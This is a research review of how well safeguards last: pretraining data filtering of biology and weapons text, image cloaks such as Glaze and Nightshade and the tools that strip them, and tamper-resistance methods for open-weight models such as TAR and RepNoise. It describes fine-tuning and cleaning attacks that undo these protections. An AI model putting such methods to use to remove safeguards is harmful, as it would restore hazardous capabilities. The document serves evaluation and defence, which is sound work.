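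The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting good training text could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. If so, filtering mainly stops people who cannot get the text or would not recognise it, and does little to stop a biologist who knows the literature and has a modest budget.

An attacker may not need to train the model if they can put the relevant text in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences tested, alone or together, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

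In a 2025 footnote, the researchers played down this weakness, arguing that someone who can find the right passage can also read it without a model's help. O'Brien has since changed position, writing in autumn 2026 that the footnote reflected an era of chatbots. Despite already knowing how to code, O'Brien reported getting "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that automate experiments. O'Brien now calls filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models and worries that the paper painted "a too rosy picture". A robust safeguard would have to stop a model from learning the material later or reasoning about it when a user supplies it, and O'Brien thinks the science for that is missing.

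A reader of O'Brien's original summary raised a related objection, that a model that knows enough physics and chemistry might work out the missing facts if someone describes the desired effect without naming the weapon. Small models reason too poorly for this to matter much. But the objection gets stronger as models improve, and a developer could prevent this only by removing the model's knowledge of general science or weakening its reasoning.

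### When the filter leaves too much behind

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that OpenAI reused a filter for hazardous content from an earlier model and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability for which the company had not made the same cut. After training both models to stop refusing, they found that the cut had made no substantial difference, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

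Half of a dataset still contains most of its facts. If OpenAI dropped documents at random, a fact that appeared in ten of them had only about a one in a thousand chance of disappearing (0.5<sup>10</sup>). The result is therefore weak evidence about a filter that removes nearly everything on a subject. Wallace and colleagues found it reassuring in one respect, because if twice as much biology text makes so little difference, an attacker who trains gpt-oss on more of it may not gain much quickly.

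*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in a controlled setting. The researchers labelled only half of their training data, so the filter missed the unwanted documents in the other half. On the subjects the filter was supposed to remove, the resulting model did as well as an unfiltered model that had received 85% of the full training. Shilov and colleagues likewise saw protection fall quickly when even a few unwanted documents got through.

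Anthropic's trial of pretraining data filtering had a modest effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the model's score on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would have scored 25%, so filtering cut the model's above-chance score by a third. Choosing a filter in advance also proved hard. The classifier that did best on their test documents was too expensive to run on everything, and when they used it as a second check, the filtered model did slightly better on the weapons questions than an unfiltered one. They did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

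Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work but may depend on details of how it is done, such as how much data is removed, which developers seldom publish. In his 2026 post, O'Brien mentions that Moonshot, a Chinese company, said it had filtered the data for its new Kimi model to limit hacking ability. He considers the results on Moonshot's private benchmarks weak.

### Larger models and finer filters

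Rathi and Radford removed single tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, so a page about growing vegetables can stay in without its sentence on foodborne illness. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, token filtering left a model as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and wrongly answered one question with the claim that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

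Filtering made a bigger difference in larger models. Rathi and Radford found this in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues in models of up to 5 billion. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on every subject mostly by learning how language works in general, which they can do from any text, while large models also learn specifics found only in text on the subject. The trend is encouraging, but gpt-oss-120b has more than 20 times as many parameters as the largest model in either study.

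Maiwald and colleagues saw the same trend in protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins. Biologists usually publish the weights of these models. The researchers left viral proteins out of the training data for models of up to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses and stayed about as good at others. Training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance at every size, for less than $80 of computing even in the largest model. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so data costs would not deter an attacker as they might with text. The cost of restoring performance rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

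Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, report the result that most challenges the case for leaving knowledge out of a model. They also used medicine as the stand-in and filtered a fifth of the tokens out of the training data. A filtered model with a billion parameters caught up with an unfiltered one on medical text after only 100,000 tokens of further training, about the length of a novel. They trained another model on the same filtered data but regularly adjusted its weights to make it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. It needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many.

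So suppression can add a great deal to the protection gained by leaving knowledge out, if it happens throughout pre-training. Unlearning applied to the finished model added only about 50%. O'Brien and colleagues had tried something comparable by mixing false biology into the last phase of training, and found no convincing benefit. The false documents often raised the models' scores, perhaps because the models learned enough of the subject's vocabulary from them to guess better.

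| Study | Largest model tested | Material removed | Further training needed to match an unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Text related to biological threats | More than 305 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology articles in Wikipedia | 85 to 92 million tokens, against 13 million after unlearning |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | 13 times as much as after unlearning with token filtering; 1.5 times with document filtering |
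| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion (proteins) | Viral proteins | At most 1.4 billion tokens, for under $80 |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | 0.1 million tokens; 2.1 million with suppression during pre-training |

The token counts differ by a factor of thousands, partly because the studies define recovery differently. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer exam questions. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted the text of medical papers, and a model can get better at that by picking up their style and vocabulary before it has learned much medicine. Comparisons within each study are more reliable. In all three studies that compared the methods directly, filtering held up better than safeguards added after training, by a factor of 1.5 to more than ten.

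### Knowledge and behaviour

Casper and colleagues conclude from the work so far that filtering training data can build durable safeguards when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It has not done so for some niche scientific topics or for simple behaviours, such as toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. Models trained on data without toxic text have sometimes been easier to manipulate than those trained on unfiltered data, even after safety training.

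O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because a precise technical fact appears in only a small share of documents, so a developer can remove most of its sources. A tendency to insult people or do as they ask requires no particular fact, and a model can pick it up from almost any text. Some researchers also think that a model has to see bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows little about. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the others. To recognise a medical question, it apparently needed only to tell familiar material from unfamiliar. The document-filtered model did worse and refused harmless questions nearly as often as medical ones.

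Filtering is hardest where the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. Casper and colleagues give the example of offensive hacking and defensive security. Anthropic has acknowledged that some capabilities might be so entangled with general knowledge that no method could separate them cleanly. A developer would then have to choose between a filter that leaves dangerous knowledge in and one that makes the model much less useful.

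### Why pictures and watermarks are different

This problem is most severe for cloaked photographs, because the sensitive part is also the part the owner wants to share. The woman in the opening example wants friends to recognise her, so the picture she posts shows her face in full, and the cloak only disturbs how some models process it. To leave nothing to recover, she would have to black out her face or keep the picture offline. An artist who wants customers to see a style can't leave it out either.

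Developers of image models already filter some material out of their training data, such as images of child sexual abuse, and could leave out an artist's work in the same way. But the developers make that choice, not the artist.

A watermark works only if its hidden signal survives, so the signal's absence helps the attacker. A missing mark does not show that anyone has tampered with the picture, since ordinary photographs have none.

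## Image cloaking against newer models

A cloak protects an image only as long as models misread the image, and the cloak's developers can test this only on existing models they can download.

### How face cloaks work

A face recognition system uses a feature extractor to turn each face into a list of numbers, then names a new photo by finding the stored picture whose list is closest. Fawkes and LowKey, a similar tool that researchers put online in January 2021, alter a picture so that its list moves away from the person's usual lists. The list for a later, unaltered photo of the person may then be closer to the lists for somebody else's pictures.

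The tool finds a suitable alteration by adjusting the pixels little by little and checking how an extractor's output changes, while keeping the total change too small for people to notice easily. Because the company's extractor is secret, the developers use public ones, called surrogate models, and rely on the effect carrying over to other extractors, which is known as transfer. The first version of Fawkes used a surrogate called WebFace, and the April 2021 version used one called Celeb1M.

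### Face cloaks on unfamiliar models

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested transfer with FaceScrub, a collection of more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. They cloaked 70% of one celebrity's pictures, using each tool's strongest setting. The recognition system stored these along with unaltered pictures of the other 529 people, then had to identify the celebrity in the remaining 30%, which were uncloaked. The researchers repeated this with 20 celebrities and averaged the error rates.

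On WebFace the cloaks worked fairly well. The system got 55% to 77% of cloaked users' photos wrong, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for people without a cloak. Even this vulnerable model still identified cloaked users in roughly a quarter to a half of their photos. The results also depended on how the system matched photos to names. When the researchers replaced the search for the closest picture with a simple classifier trained to choose from a fixed list of names, the error rates for LowKey and the newer Fawkes rose from 73–77% to at least 93%.

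The first version of Fawkes had little effect on any extractor except WebFace. The April 2021 version misled its target, Celeb1M, and three other well-known extractors, but failed against a newer one called MagFace. LowKey misled MagFace and failed only against a model that the researchers made by retraining CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions, to recognise faces.

LowKey still had some effect. The retrained CLIP got 16% of the photos of LowKey users wrong, about twice its usual error rate. CLIP was also somewhat less accurate than MagFace on ordinary photos, which might have put a company off using it. But the researchers showed that a company could run the two models together without losing any of MagFace's accuracy.

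These results are good evidence that a cloak made for one model may not work on another, whatever their ages. It is less clear that they show cloaks failing as recognition improves, which is how Radiya-Dixit and colleagues present them. MagFace came out eight months after the first version of Fawkes, but a month before the later version that did well on older extractors and failed on MagFace. CLIP and LowKey appeared in the same month, and the first Fawkes failed against extractors that were older than it was. Users still have a problem, because a cloak's makers will not have tested it on future models. But the face experiments provide little evidence of how quickly a cloak that works today will stop working.

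The test with alterations made for 2015 image classifiers measures the effect of time more directly. A classifier from December 2015 that the researchers had not used to compute the alterations had the right answer among its top five guesses for 36% of the altered pictures. The figure was 39% to 44% for models from 2016, 54% to 58% for those from 2017, and 70% and 79% for the two from 2018. The alterations still had some effect on the best model from 2020, whose first guess was right for 57% of the altered pictures and 83% of the originals.

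The classifiers' age probably did not directly cause the differences in their scores. Two from May 2019 had the same design but were trained differently, and they scored 61% and 76% on the altered pictures. The test differs from cloaking because it used pictures of ordinary objects, and because the researchers showed the altered pictures to finished models instead of storing them as examples of a person. The results still make it likely that cloaks gradually lose protection too, but they don't show how quickly this happens for faces.

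### One weak picture is enough

Mixing old and new Fawkes cloaks cut Celeb1M's error rate from 100% to 6% because a recognition system needs only one stored picture that resembles the new photo. The old cloak did not work against Celeb1M, so pictures with that cloak were almost as useful to the system as unaltered ones. For the same reason, a single uncloaked picture among many cloaked ones greatly weakened the protection.

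A company that knows about a cloak can defeat it without waiting for a better model. The researchers used the public cloaking tools to train an extractor on cloaked pictures, and its error rate was no higher for people who used Fawkes or LowKey than for anyone else. They also built a detector that found 99.8% of cloaked pictures and hardly ever flagged an ordinary one. A detector trained only on Fawkes pictures was 99.4% accurate on LowKey pictures, though one trained only on LowKey pictures was just 72% accurate on Fawkes pictures. Separate teams designed the two tools, but their alterations evidently have something in common.

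The main results held on a second collection, which had pictures of 150 celebrities. Both collections contained clean, cropped faces, and only one person at a time used a cloak, which may have made recognition easier than it would be for a real scraper. On the other hand, the researchers counted only the system's first guess. Police looking for a suspect might accept a list of 50 candidates, and a cloak would then have to keep the person off the whole list.

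### How style cloaks work

Cloaking tools for artists have to work against a different kind of model, the image generator. In a generator such as Stable Diffusion, an encoder compresses each picture into a shorter code. A denoiser learns to turn random noise into such codes, guided by a caption, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture. A forger fine-tunes the generator on an artist's pictures, captioned with the artist's name or another label, and then uses that label to request new pictures.

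Glaze targets the encoder. It first picks another style, which might be Van Gogh's if the user paints like Edvard Munch, and makes a version of the user's picture in that style. It then alters the original so that the encoder gives it a code as close as possible to that of the restyled version, while keeping the visible change below a set limit. A model trained on such pictures should learn the wrong style. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, explain that the second style must differ enough from the artist's own to give useful protection, but not so much that the alterations become obvious.

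Mist interferes with the denoiser as well and leaves more visible marks than Glaze. Anti-DreamBooth targets only the denoiser, making its predictions as wrong as possible. The tool's developers wanted to prevent fake pictures of real people, but Hönig and colleagues found that it also hindered style copying.

Nightshade uses a similar alteration to create its false associations, which can make a model produce a cat when asked for a dog. The altered picture still looks like a dog to people and is still captioned "dog", but the model's internal representation of it resembles that of a cat. Many subjects have few pictures even in large training sets, and Martin and colleagues note that tens of altered pictures can be enough to distort one of these subjects. The damage can also spread to related words such as "wolf" and "puppy".

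Like the face cloaks, all of these tools need surrogate models, but they have an advantage because many forgers use the same few open models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 share an encoder, so an alteration that misleads it in one model will also mislead it in the other. A forger can still change the training software, process the pictures first, or switch to a generator with a different encoder.

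### Ten artists and a panel of strangers

Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on five historical artists, including Albrecht Dürer and Edward Hopper, and five living artists whose work was unlikely to be common in Stable Diffusion's training data. They protected each artist's pictures as strongly as the tools allowed and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the protected pictures. They then prompted the fine-tuned models for images of ten subjects in each artist's style, such as a shoe or an astronaut riding a horse.

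For each subject, five paid evaluators compared two generated images, one from a model trained on protected art and the other from a model trained on the same art without protection. They chose the better-looking image and, in a separate study, the one that better matched the artist's style. The success rate is the share of votes for the image from the model trained on protected art. With 10 subjects per artist, each artist's rate rests on 50 votes per question. A rate near 0% means that the cloak ruined the imitation, while 50% means that the evaluators had no preference, so the protection made no difference.

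| Tool | Ordinary copying: quality | Ordinary copying: style | Best single method against the cloak: quality | Best single method against the cloak: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze 1.1.1 | 22% | 31% | 39% | 42% |
| Mist | 9% | 19% | 43% | 44% |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 12% | 22% | 45% | 44% |

The table gives averages over the ten artists. In the "ordinary copying" columns, where the forger did nothing about the cloak, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth clearly spoiled the imitations. Glaze was less effective than in its developers' own evaluation, which implied a success rate of at most 10% by this measure. Hönig and colleagues traced the gap to small differences in how the forger fine-tunes the generator. They used a standard public program chosen without regard to Glaze, while the program from Glaze's developers used an older version of Stable Diffusion and imitated even unprotected art less well.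 Glaze therefore lost some of its effect even though no one attacked it and the model was no newer than the tool.

The researchers tried four simple ways of getting past the cloaks. The most effective had a median success rate across the ten artists of above 40% against every tool. When they kept the best of the four results for each image, the average success rates were between 51% and 62%. These rates can exceed 50% because the comparison image, made from unprotected art, came from a single attempt. The most effective method used only techniques that predated the tools, so this study too is more about untested methods than later ones.

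Some artists were much easier to imitate from cloaked pictures than others. The most effective copying method, averaged over quality and style, succeeded 21% of the time for one living artist whose pictures carried Glaze and 56% of the time for another. Each figure comes from 100 votes, so chance could shift it by about ten points either way, which is too little to explain the gap. But the first artist was also hard to imitate from unprotected pictures, so Glaze may not be the reason for the lower rate. For Alphonse Mucha, Glaze did little even against ordinary copying, which succeeded 44% of the time. Artists can't tell from the tool how well it will protect their work.

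Glaze's developers, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), argued in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* that IMPRESS, an earlier method for removing Glaze's protection, had little effect for artists not famous enough for the generator to already know their work. That objection does not apply to the newer results, in which the best method succeeded 42.2% of the time for historical artists and 43.5% for living ones.

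The choice of evaluators is a weaker point, because they were online workers rather than artists. Hönig and colleagues had approached artists, but most were reluctant to help with a study that might show the tools' limits. Artists might notice flaws in an imitation that the evaluators missed. The researchers reply that customers may also be untrained, and an imitation that satisfies them can cost an artist sales.

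### Glaze 2.0 and 2.1

After the user study ended, the Glaze team released version 2.0 and advertised much better protection against the newest models, especially for smooth-surfaced art such as cartoons. Hönig and colleagues tested it on Stas Voloshin's cartoon-style art. The alterations were more visible than in the earlier version, but the imitation was still almost perfect. An updated version of Mist did no better. The researchers judged these results by eye on one artist's pictures, without a new panel of evaluators.

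The Glaze team ran its own tests and agreed that the critics' best method had greatly weakened version 1, but found only "some impact" on version 2.0. The team added that cleaning a picture removes some of the artist's own detail along with the cloak, which especially damages faces, textured art and high-contrast art. After the critics shared their program, the team acknowledged that it produced better images than the team's own imitation had. The method worked best on smooth pictures with clear colours and on styles that generators already know well, such as anime and cartoons. Voloshin's work is roughly of this kind, so the critics' check of version 2.0 probably used one of the artists that version protects least. It might have protected a painter who uses heavy texture better.

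Version 2.1 followed in 2024. The team described it as a set of short-term adjustments against this one method, with a stronger update to come. They illustrated the improvement with sample pictures of several kinds of art but gave no success rates. Hönig and colleagues accept that version 2.1 protects against the specific methods they had described. But *GLEAN* (2024) soon reported promising results in removing version 2.1's protection. Glaze's website still offered 2.1 as its current version in May 2026, so new users would have got this version for about two years.

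### LightShed and the version question

In August 2025, *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presented a system that finds cloaked pictures and removes the cloak. The system learns what the alterations look like from examples produced by the public tools. It recognised 99.98% of pictures altered with Nightshade and flagged no unaltered ones. According to the University of Cambridge, people had by then downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times in total.

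The 99.98% figure is the detection rate for Nightshade. Foerster and colleagues also list Glaze among the tools they defeated, but their summary gives no rate for it. Detection alone might suit some artists, because a company that can spot Nightshade pictures may leave them out of its training data, which is what many of the tool's users wanted. Removing Nightshade from the pictures is worse for these artists, because the company can then train on their work safely.

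LightShed defeated Glaze, but it is unclear which version. The paper's summary, the university's announcement and LightShed's project page give no version number. Glaze 2.1 was already out when the researchers deposited their files, *Lightshed Artifact* (2025), in January 2025, so they could have used it but may not have. The result is therefore strong evidence against Nightshade, but weaker evidence against the version of Glaze that artists were using in 2025.

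In 2025, Martin and colleagues took nine pictures in different styles and altered copies of each with Glaze, with Nightshade and with both. They used the publicly released tools at the recommended settings, so Glaze was probably version 2.1. They then ran LightShed, without adjusting it, on all 36 pictures, including the originals. The alterations were consistently detectable, and applying Nightshade and then Glaze, as a cautious artist might, made them easier to detect.

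They also examined why software so easily detects cloaked pictures that look unchanged to people. Unlike random noise, the alterations follow the shapes in the picture and form regular patterns that recur from one picture to the next, so a model that has seen enough examples can predict what a cloak has added. This is a difficult problem for the developers because artists need a tool they can run themselves, and every copy can produce more training examples for a system like LightShed.

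### Sturdier encoders and sturdier cloaks

Image generators can also become less sensitive to cloaks as their parts improve. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) describes an encoder trained to tolerate small disturbances better, which reduced the effects of Nightshade, Mist and Glaze. This stability is useful for other reasons, so a company might adopt such an encoder without intending to defeat cloaks. Glaze would be especially exposed to this change because it depends on misleading the encoder.

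Some researchers have responded by making cloaks that are harder to remove. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) observe in *BlurGuard* that most cloaks add an unnatural amount of fine detail, which people overlook but cleaning software can separate from the rest of the picture. BlurGuard divides the picture into regions, such as a person and the background, and blurs the cloak by a different amount in each. It chooses the amounts so that the mixture of coarse and fine detail stays close to the original's.

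BlurGuard is mainly meant to stop people from using AI to edit someone else's picture, for instance to put the person in a false setting. Kim and colleagues tested it on 80 photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They had the model edit the original and protected versions of each one, then measured how much the results differed with FID, a score that is higher when the protection disrupts the edit more. They also tried to remove the protection with each of seven known methods and counted only the one that weakened it most.

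| Protection | Disruption before cleaning | Disruption after the most damaging cleaning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlurGuard | 116 | 108 | 93% |
| SDS | 189 | 91 | 48% |
| PhotoGuard | 202 | 92 | 46% |
| Mist | 234 | 91 | 39% |
| AdvDM | 256 | 98 | 38% |

BlurGuard kept 93% of its effect after cleaning, while the other cloaks lost more than half of theirs. But before cleaning it disrupted the edits far less than any other cloak in the table, and after cleaning it was only about 10% ahead of the next best. It is therefore the better choice against someone who cleans pictures first, while one of the older cloaks works better against a casual editor who uses the picture as it is. Combining BlurGuard with Mist gave a stronger result, raising Mist's score after cleaning from 91.0 to 137.9. BlurGuard also did well when the editing software replaced only part of a picture, scoring 162.9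 after cleaning, compared with 133.8 for the next best cloak.

Whether cloaking works against newer models remains largely open. BlurGuard kept a small lead over the other cloaks when Kim and colleagues computed the alterations on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested them on 2.1. This is an easy transfer, because BlurGuard works by misleading the encoder and both versions use the same one. The team also ran tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and another recent generator, FLUX.1-dev, but all four models already existed when the team designed the cloak.

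The 93% comes from the developers' own tests, and LightShed was not among the seven cleaning methods they used. BlurGuard's code is public, so an attacker could train a system like LightShed on as many BlurGuard-protected pictures as it needed. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026), a broad outside test of image protections, found that general-purpose image models could defeat a wide range of cloaks and watermarks, and that larger and more advanced models were better at it. The test did not include BlurGuard.

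## Open-weight safeguards under outside testing

Developers of safeguards for open-weight models often report that their protection survives fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues put the best resistance that outside testers have confirmed at only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Some of the gap comes from the units, because one step usually uses several examples. At eight examples a step, 10,000 examples make 1,250 steps. But TAR's developers claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps, and that claim has not held up under outside testing either.

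### Four ways to resist tampering

RepNoise, short for representation noising, trains a model until its representations of harmful questions and answers, the numbers it computes internally as it processes them, resemble random noise. *Representation Noising* (2024) builds on the wrapper account, in which ordinary safety training leaves harmful knowledge in place. If noise has replaced these representations at every layer, there should be little left to restore.

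Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues compared with data filtering, also changes a model's representations. It moves the representations of harmful material far from their normal positions, so that the computation needed for a harmful answer fails.

TAR adds a rehearsal of the attack. Its developers first disrupt the model's representations of weapons knowledge, much as in RepNoise, and then train the model against simulated attackers. In simplified notation, this second stage looks for weights θ that make the following sum as small as possible:

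E<sub>a∼A</sub>[L<sub>safe</sub>(a(θ))] + λ L<sub>retain</sub>(θ)

A is a set of simulated fine-tuning attacks, a is one of them, and a(θ) is the model's weights after that attack. L<sub>safe</sub> is large if the attacked model has regained the unwanted knowledge, and E averages this over the attacks. L<sub>retain</sub> is large if the unattacked model has become worse at ordinary tasks, and λ sets how much that matters. The developers attack a copy of the model, measure how much knowledge came back, adjust the original so that the same attack would recover less, and repeat. Ordinary safety training has no counterpart to the first term, which measures the model's state after tampering. But A can contain only attacks that the developers thought of and had the resources to simulate. TAR's simulated attacks lasted 64 steps, while the attacks it was supposed to withstand lasted 5,000.

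A self-destructing model lets the attacker's training proceed but makes it ruin the model. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), which presents a design called SEAM, traces the idea to work by Peter Henderson and colleagues in 2023. Write L<sub>h</sub> for the model's error on harmful examples and L<sub>c</sub> for its error on ordinary tasks. The gradient ∇L<sub>h</sub> is the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise L<sub>h</sub> fastest, so an attacker who wants better harmful answers moves the weights a small distance η the opposite way. To a first approximation, this changes the error on ordinary tasks by

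−η ∇L<sub>h</sub> · ∇L<sub>c</sub>

SEAM trains the two gradients to point in opposing directions. Their product is then negative and the change in loss is positive, so every step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. This approximation holds only close to the released weights. If an attacker moves further away, the gradients may no longer oppose each other.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, sort fifteen designs by how they are supposed to defeat the attacker. Three, including SEAM, are self-destructing, and the other twelve, including RepNoise and TAR, are meant to keep the model from becoming harmful. The researchers argue that all fifteen share a weakness because each relies on a limited picture of the attacker, such as a short simulated attack or a small change to the weights, and nothing enforces the protection after release.

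### Repeating the developers' own tests

In December 2024, Qi and colleagues re-examined RepNoise and TAR, using the protected models that the developers had released. They mostly used attacks that the developers claimed their safeguards could withstand, and consulted both teams to check their implementations of the methods. Henderson was one of the researchers, so the group was not hostile to the idea of durable safeguards.

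RepNoise's developers reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their test contained no randomness, so each attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues added randomness and ran each attack five times. The original figures fell within the range of the new results, but in two of the cases, the worst run left the model almost as harmful as one without RepNoise.

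The same thing happened with TAR. Its developers measured success with the biology questions from WMDP, on which guessing scores 25%, and reported that two attacks failed completely and a third raised the score to about 45%. In the repeated tests, each of the three attacks raised the score above 60% at least once, close to the unprotected model's score.

A single run doesn't reliably show how well a safeguard works, because the attacker can try again and keep the best result. If a safeguard defeats 70% of attempts, an attacker who makes five independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup> ≈ 83%.

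Attacks often succeeded more reliably when the researchers replaced the developers' training program with a widely used standard one or slightly changed how the fine-tuning ran. The researchers traced some of TAR's apparent strength to attacks in which training became unstable early on. A safeguard that depends on such instability may stop a careless attacker, but it does not remove the knowledge from the model.

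Even the way questions were asked could change the result. The first released version of TAR scored at chance on the biology questions in the usual test format. When the researchers asked the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45%, with its weights unchanged. TAR's developers independently found that biology text had contaminated the data they used to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. They released a corrected version, which scored low in both formats.

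The corrected version had a different problem, which was that it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. Qi and colleagues compared it with the unprotected model on a wider range of tests than the developers had used:

| Test | Without TAR | With TAR (corrected version) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66% | 55% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74% | 5% |
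| Programming (HumanEval) | 55% | 21% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4% | 19% |

The last row shows that TAR made the model worse at weapons questions but also more likely to help with other harmful requests, perhaps because the extra training had weakened the model's original tendency to refuse.

Qi and colleagues also criticised TAR's developers for averaging results over all 28 test attacks. The developers had found that one common kind of fine-tuning got past their safeguard, but it made up only 2 of the 28. If, say, 26 attacks leave a model at 25% and the other two raise it to 65%, the average is only 28%. The average is the result to expect from an attacker who picks a method at random, but a real attacker would use one of the two that work.

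Fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless material restored much of the lost ability in both RepNoise and TAR models, as it had with circuit breaking in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments. Much of the harmful information must therefore have survived in the weights, although the RepNoise paper described the method as removing it.

### A common test for 21 models

Qi and colleagues studied only two methods, so they did not establish whether other safeguards would do better. The developers of those other safeguards had used different attacks and measures of harm, which made their claims hard to compare. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to the same nine kinds of tampering. Some imitated a user who accidentally weakens a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose, while others were deliberate attacks. For each model, they used software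 to search through dozens of variations of each attack and kept the most damaging one.

To measure harm, they used StrongREJECT, which scores each answer to a harmful request between 0 and 1. A refusal scores low, and an answer that complies scores higher the more specific and convincing it is. This separates vague replies from detailed instructions, which a simple count of refusals would not. But a convincing answer may still be wrong, so a high score doesn't show that someone could carry out the instructions.

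The researchers counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A model that started at 45%, for example, had to stay above about 40%. Without this limit, the search sometimes produced models that complied with every request but could do very little. The most harmful version of Qwen3-8B had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

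Even with the limit in place, every model's harmfulness score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no special protection reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, scored about the same or higher in preliminary tests, so the weakness isn't confined to small models. Taking each model's worst result from many noisy ones overstates harm a little, but it can hardly explain scores this high across all 21 models.

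Five of the 21 models were versions of the same Llama model, each with a different safeguard. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Eight points of this loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from incorrect answers. CRL, a method derived from circuit breaking, barely reduced the model's ability. It lowered average harmfulness after innocent fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but did not change the average after deliberate attacks. The other three safeguards, including circuit breaking, showed no clear benefit.

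These results are only indirect evidence about TAR's main claim. TamperBench measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, but TAR's 5,000-step claim was about weapons knowledge. TAR's developers reported only a marginal gain for refusals. The repeated biology tests by Qi and colleagues are better evidence against the 5,000-step claim.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published safeguards to three models, using the settings each method's developers chose. Four of the seven, including the self-destructing design SDD, left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the unprotected level on two of the models. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to below 10% and still allowed average harmfulness of at least 0.70. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. The developers' settings may suit some models badly,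 so better tuning might have helped.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, approached the comparison differently by measuring models throughout an attack. Two safeguards may end in the same state even though one failed almost at once and the other held for most of the attack. At each check t, the researchers multiplied two numbers:

score(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is the share of ordinary questions that it gets right. The final result averages the combined score over the whole attack, so a model has to be safe and useful at the same time to do well.

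TAR scored 0.145, the lowest of eleven models. An unprotected Llama model scored 0.316, one with circuit breaking 0.297, and one with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity during safety training, 0.321. The differences among these three mean little, because each test had only 100 questions and the unprotected model was a slightly newer version of Llama, but TAR's score is much lower. Its safety score stayed at 0.92 on average, while its capability score was only 0.14. Guessing among four answers would give a safety score of 0.75, so TAR's model answered fewer of the safety questions correctly than guessing would, probably because it often gave no usable answer.

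Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model without any special protection against tampering, had the highest score, 0.358. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest, but did not test, that its carefully chosen training data may be responsible. This would fit the results on data filtering.

### When the attacker keeps training

Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens to safeguards when an attacker keeps training the model. They applied six safeguards to four models and attacked each combination at three strengths, for a total of 72 runs. The data and the aim of the attack stayed the same throughout, so any loss of protection came from further training rather than a better method.

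In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, though even a tiny increase would count. The average increase was 0.37 on the StrongREJECT scale. On one Llama model, under the strongest attack, all six protected versions ended within 0.013 of the unprotected one.

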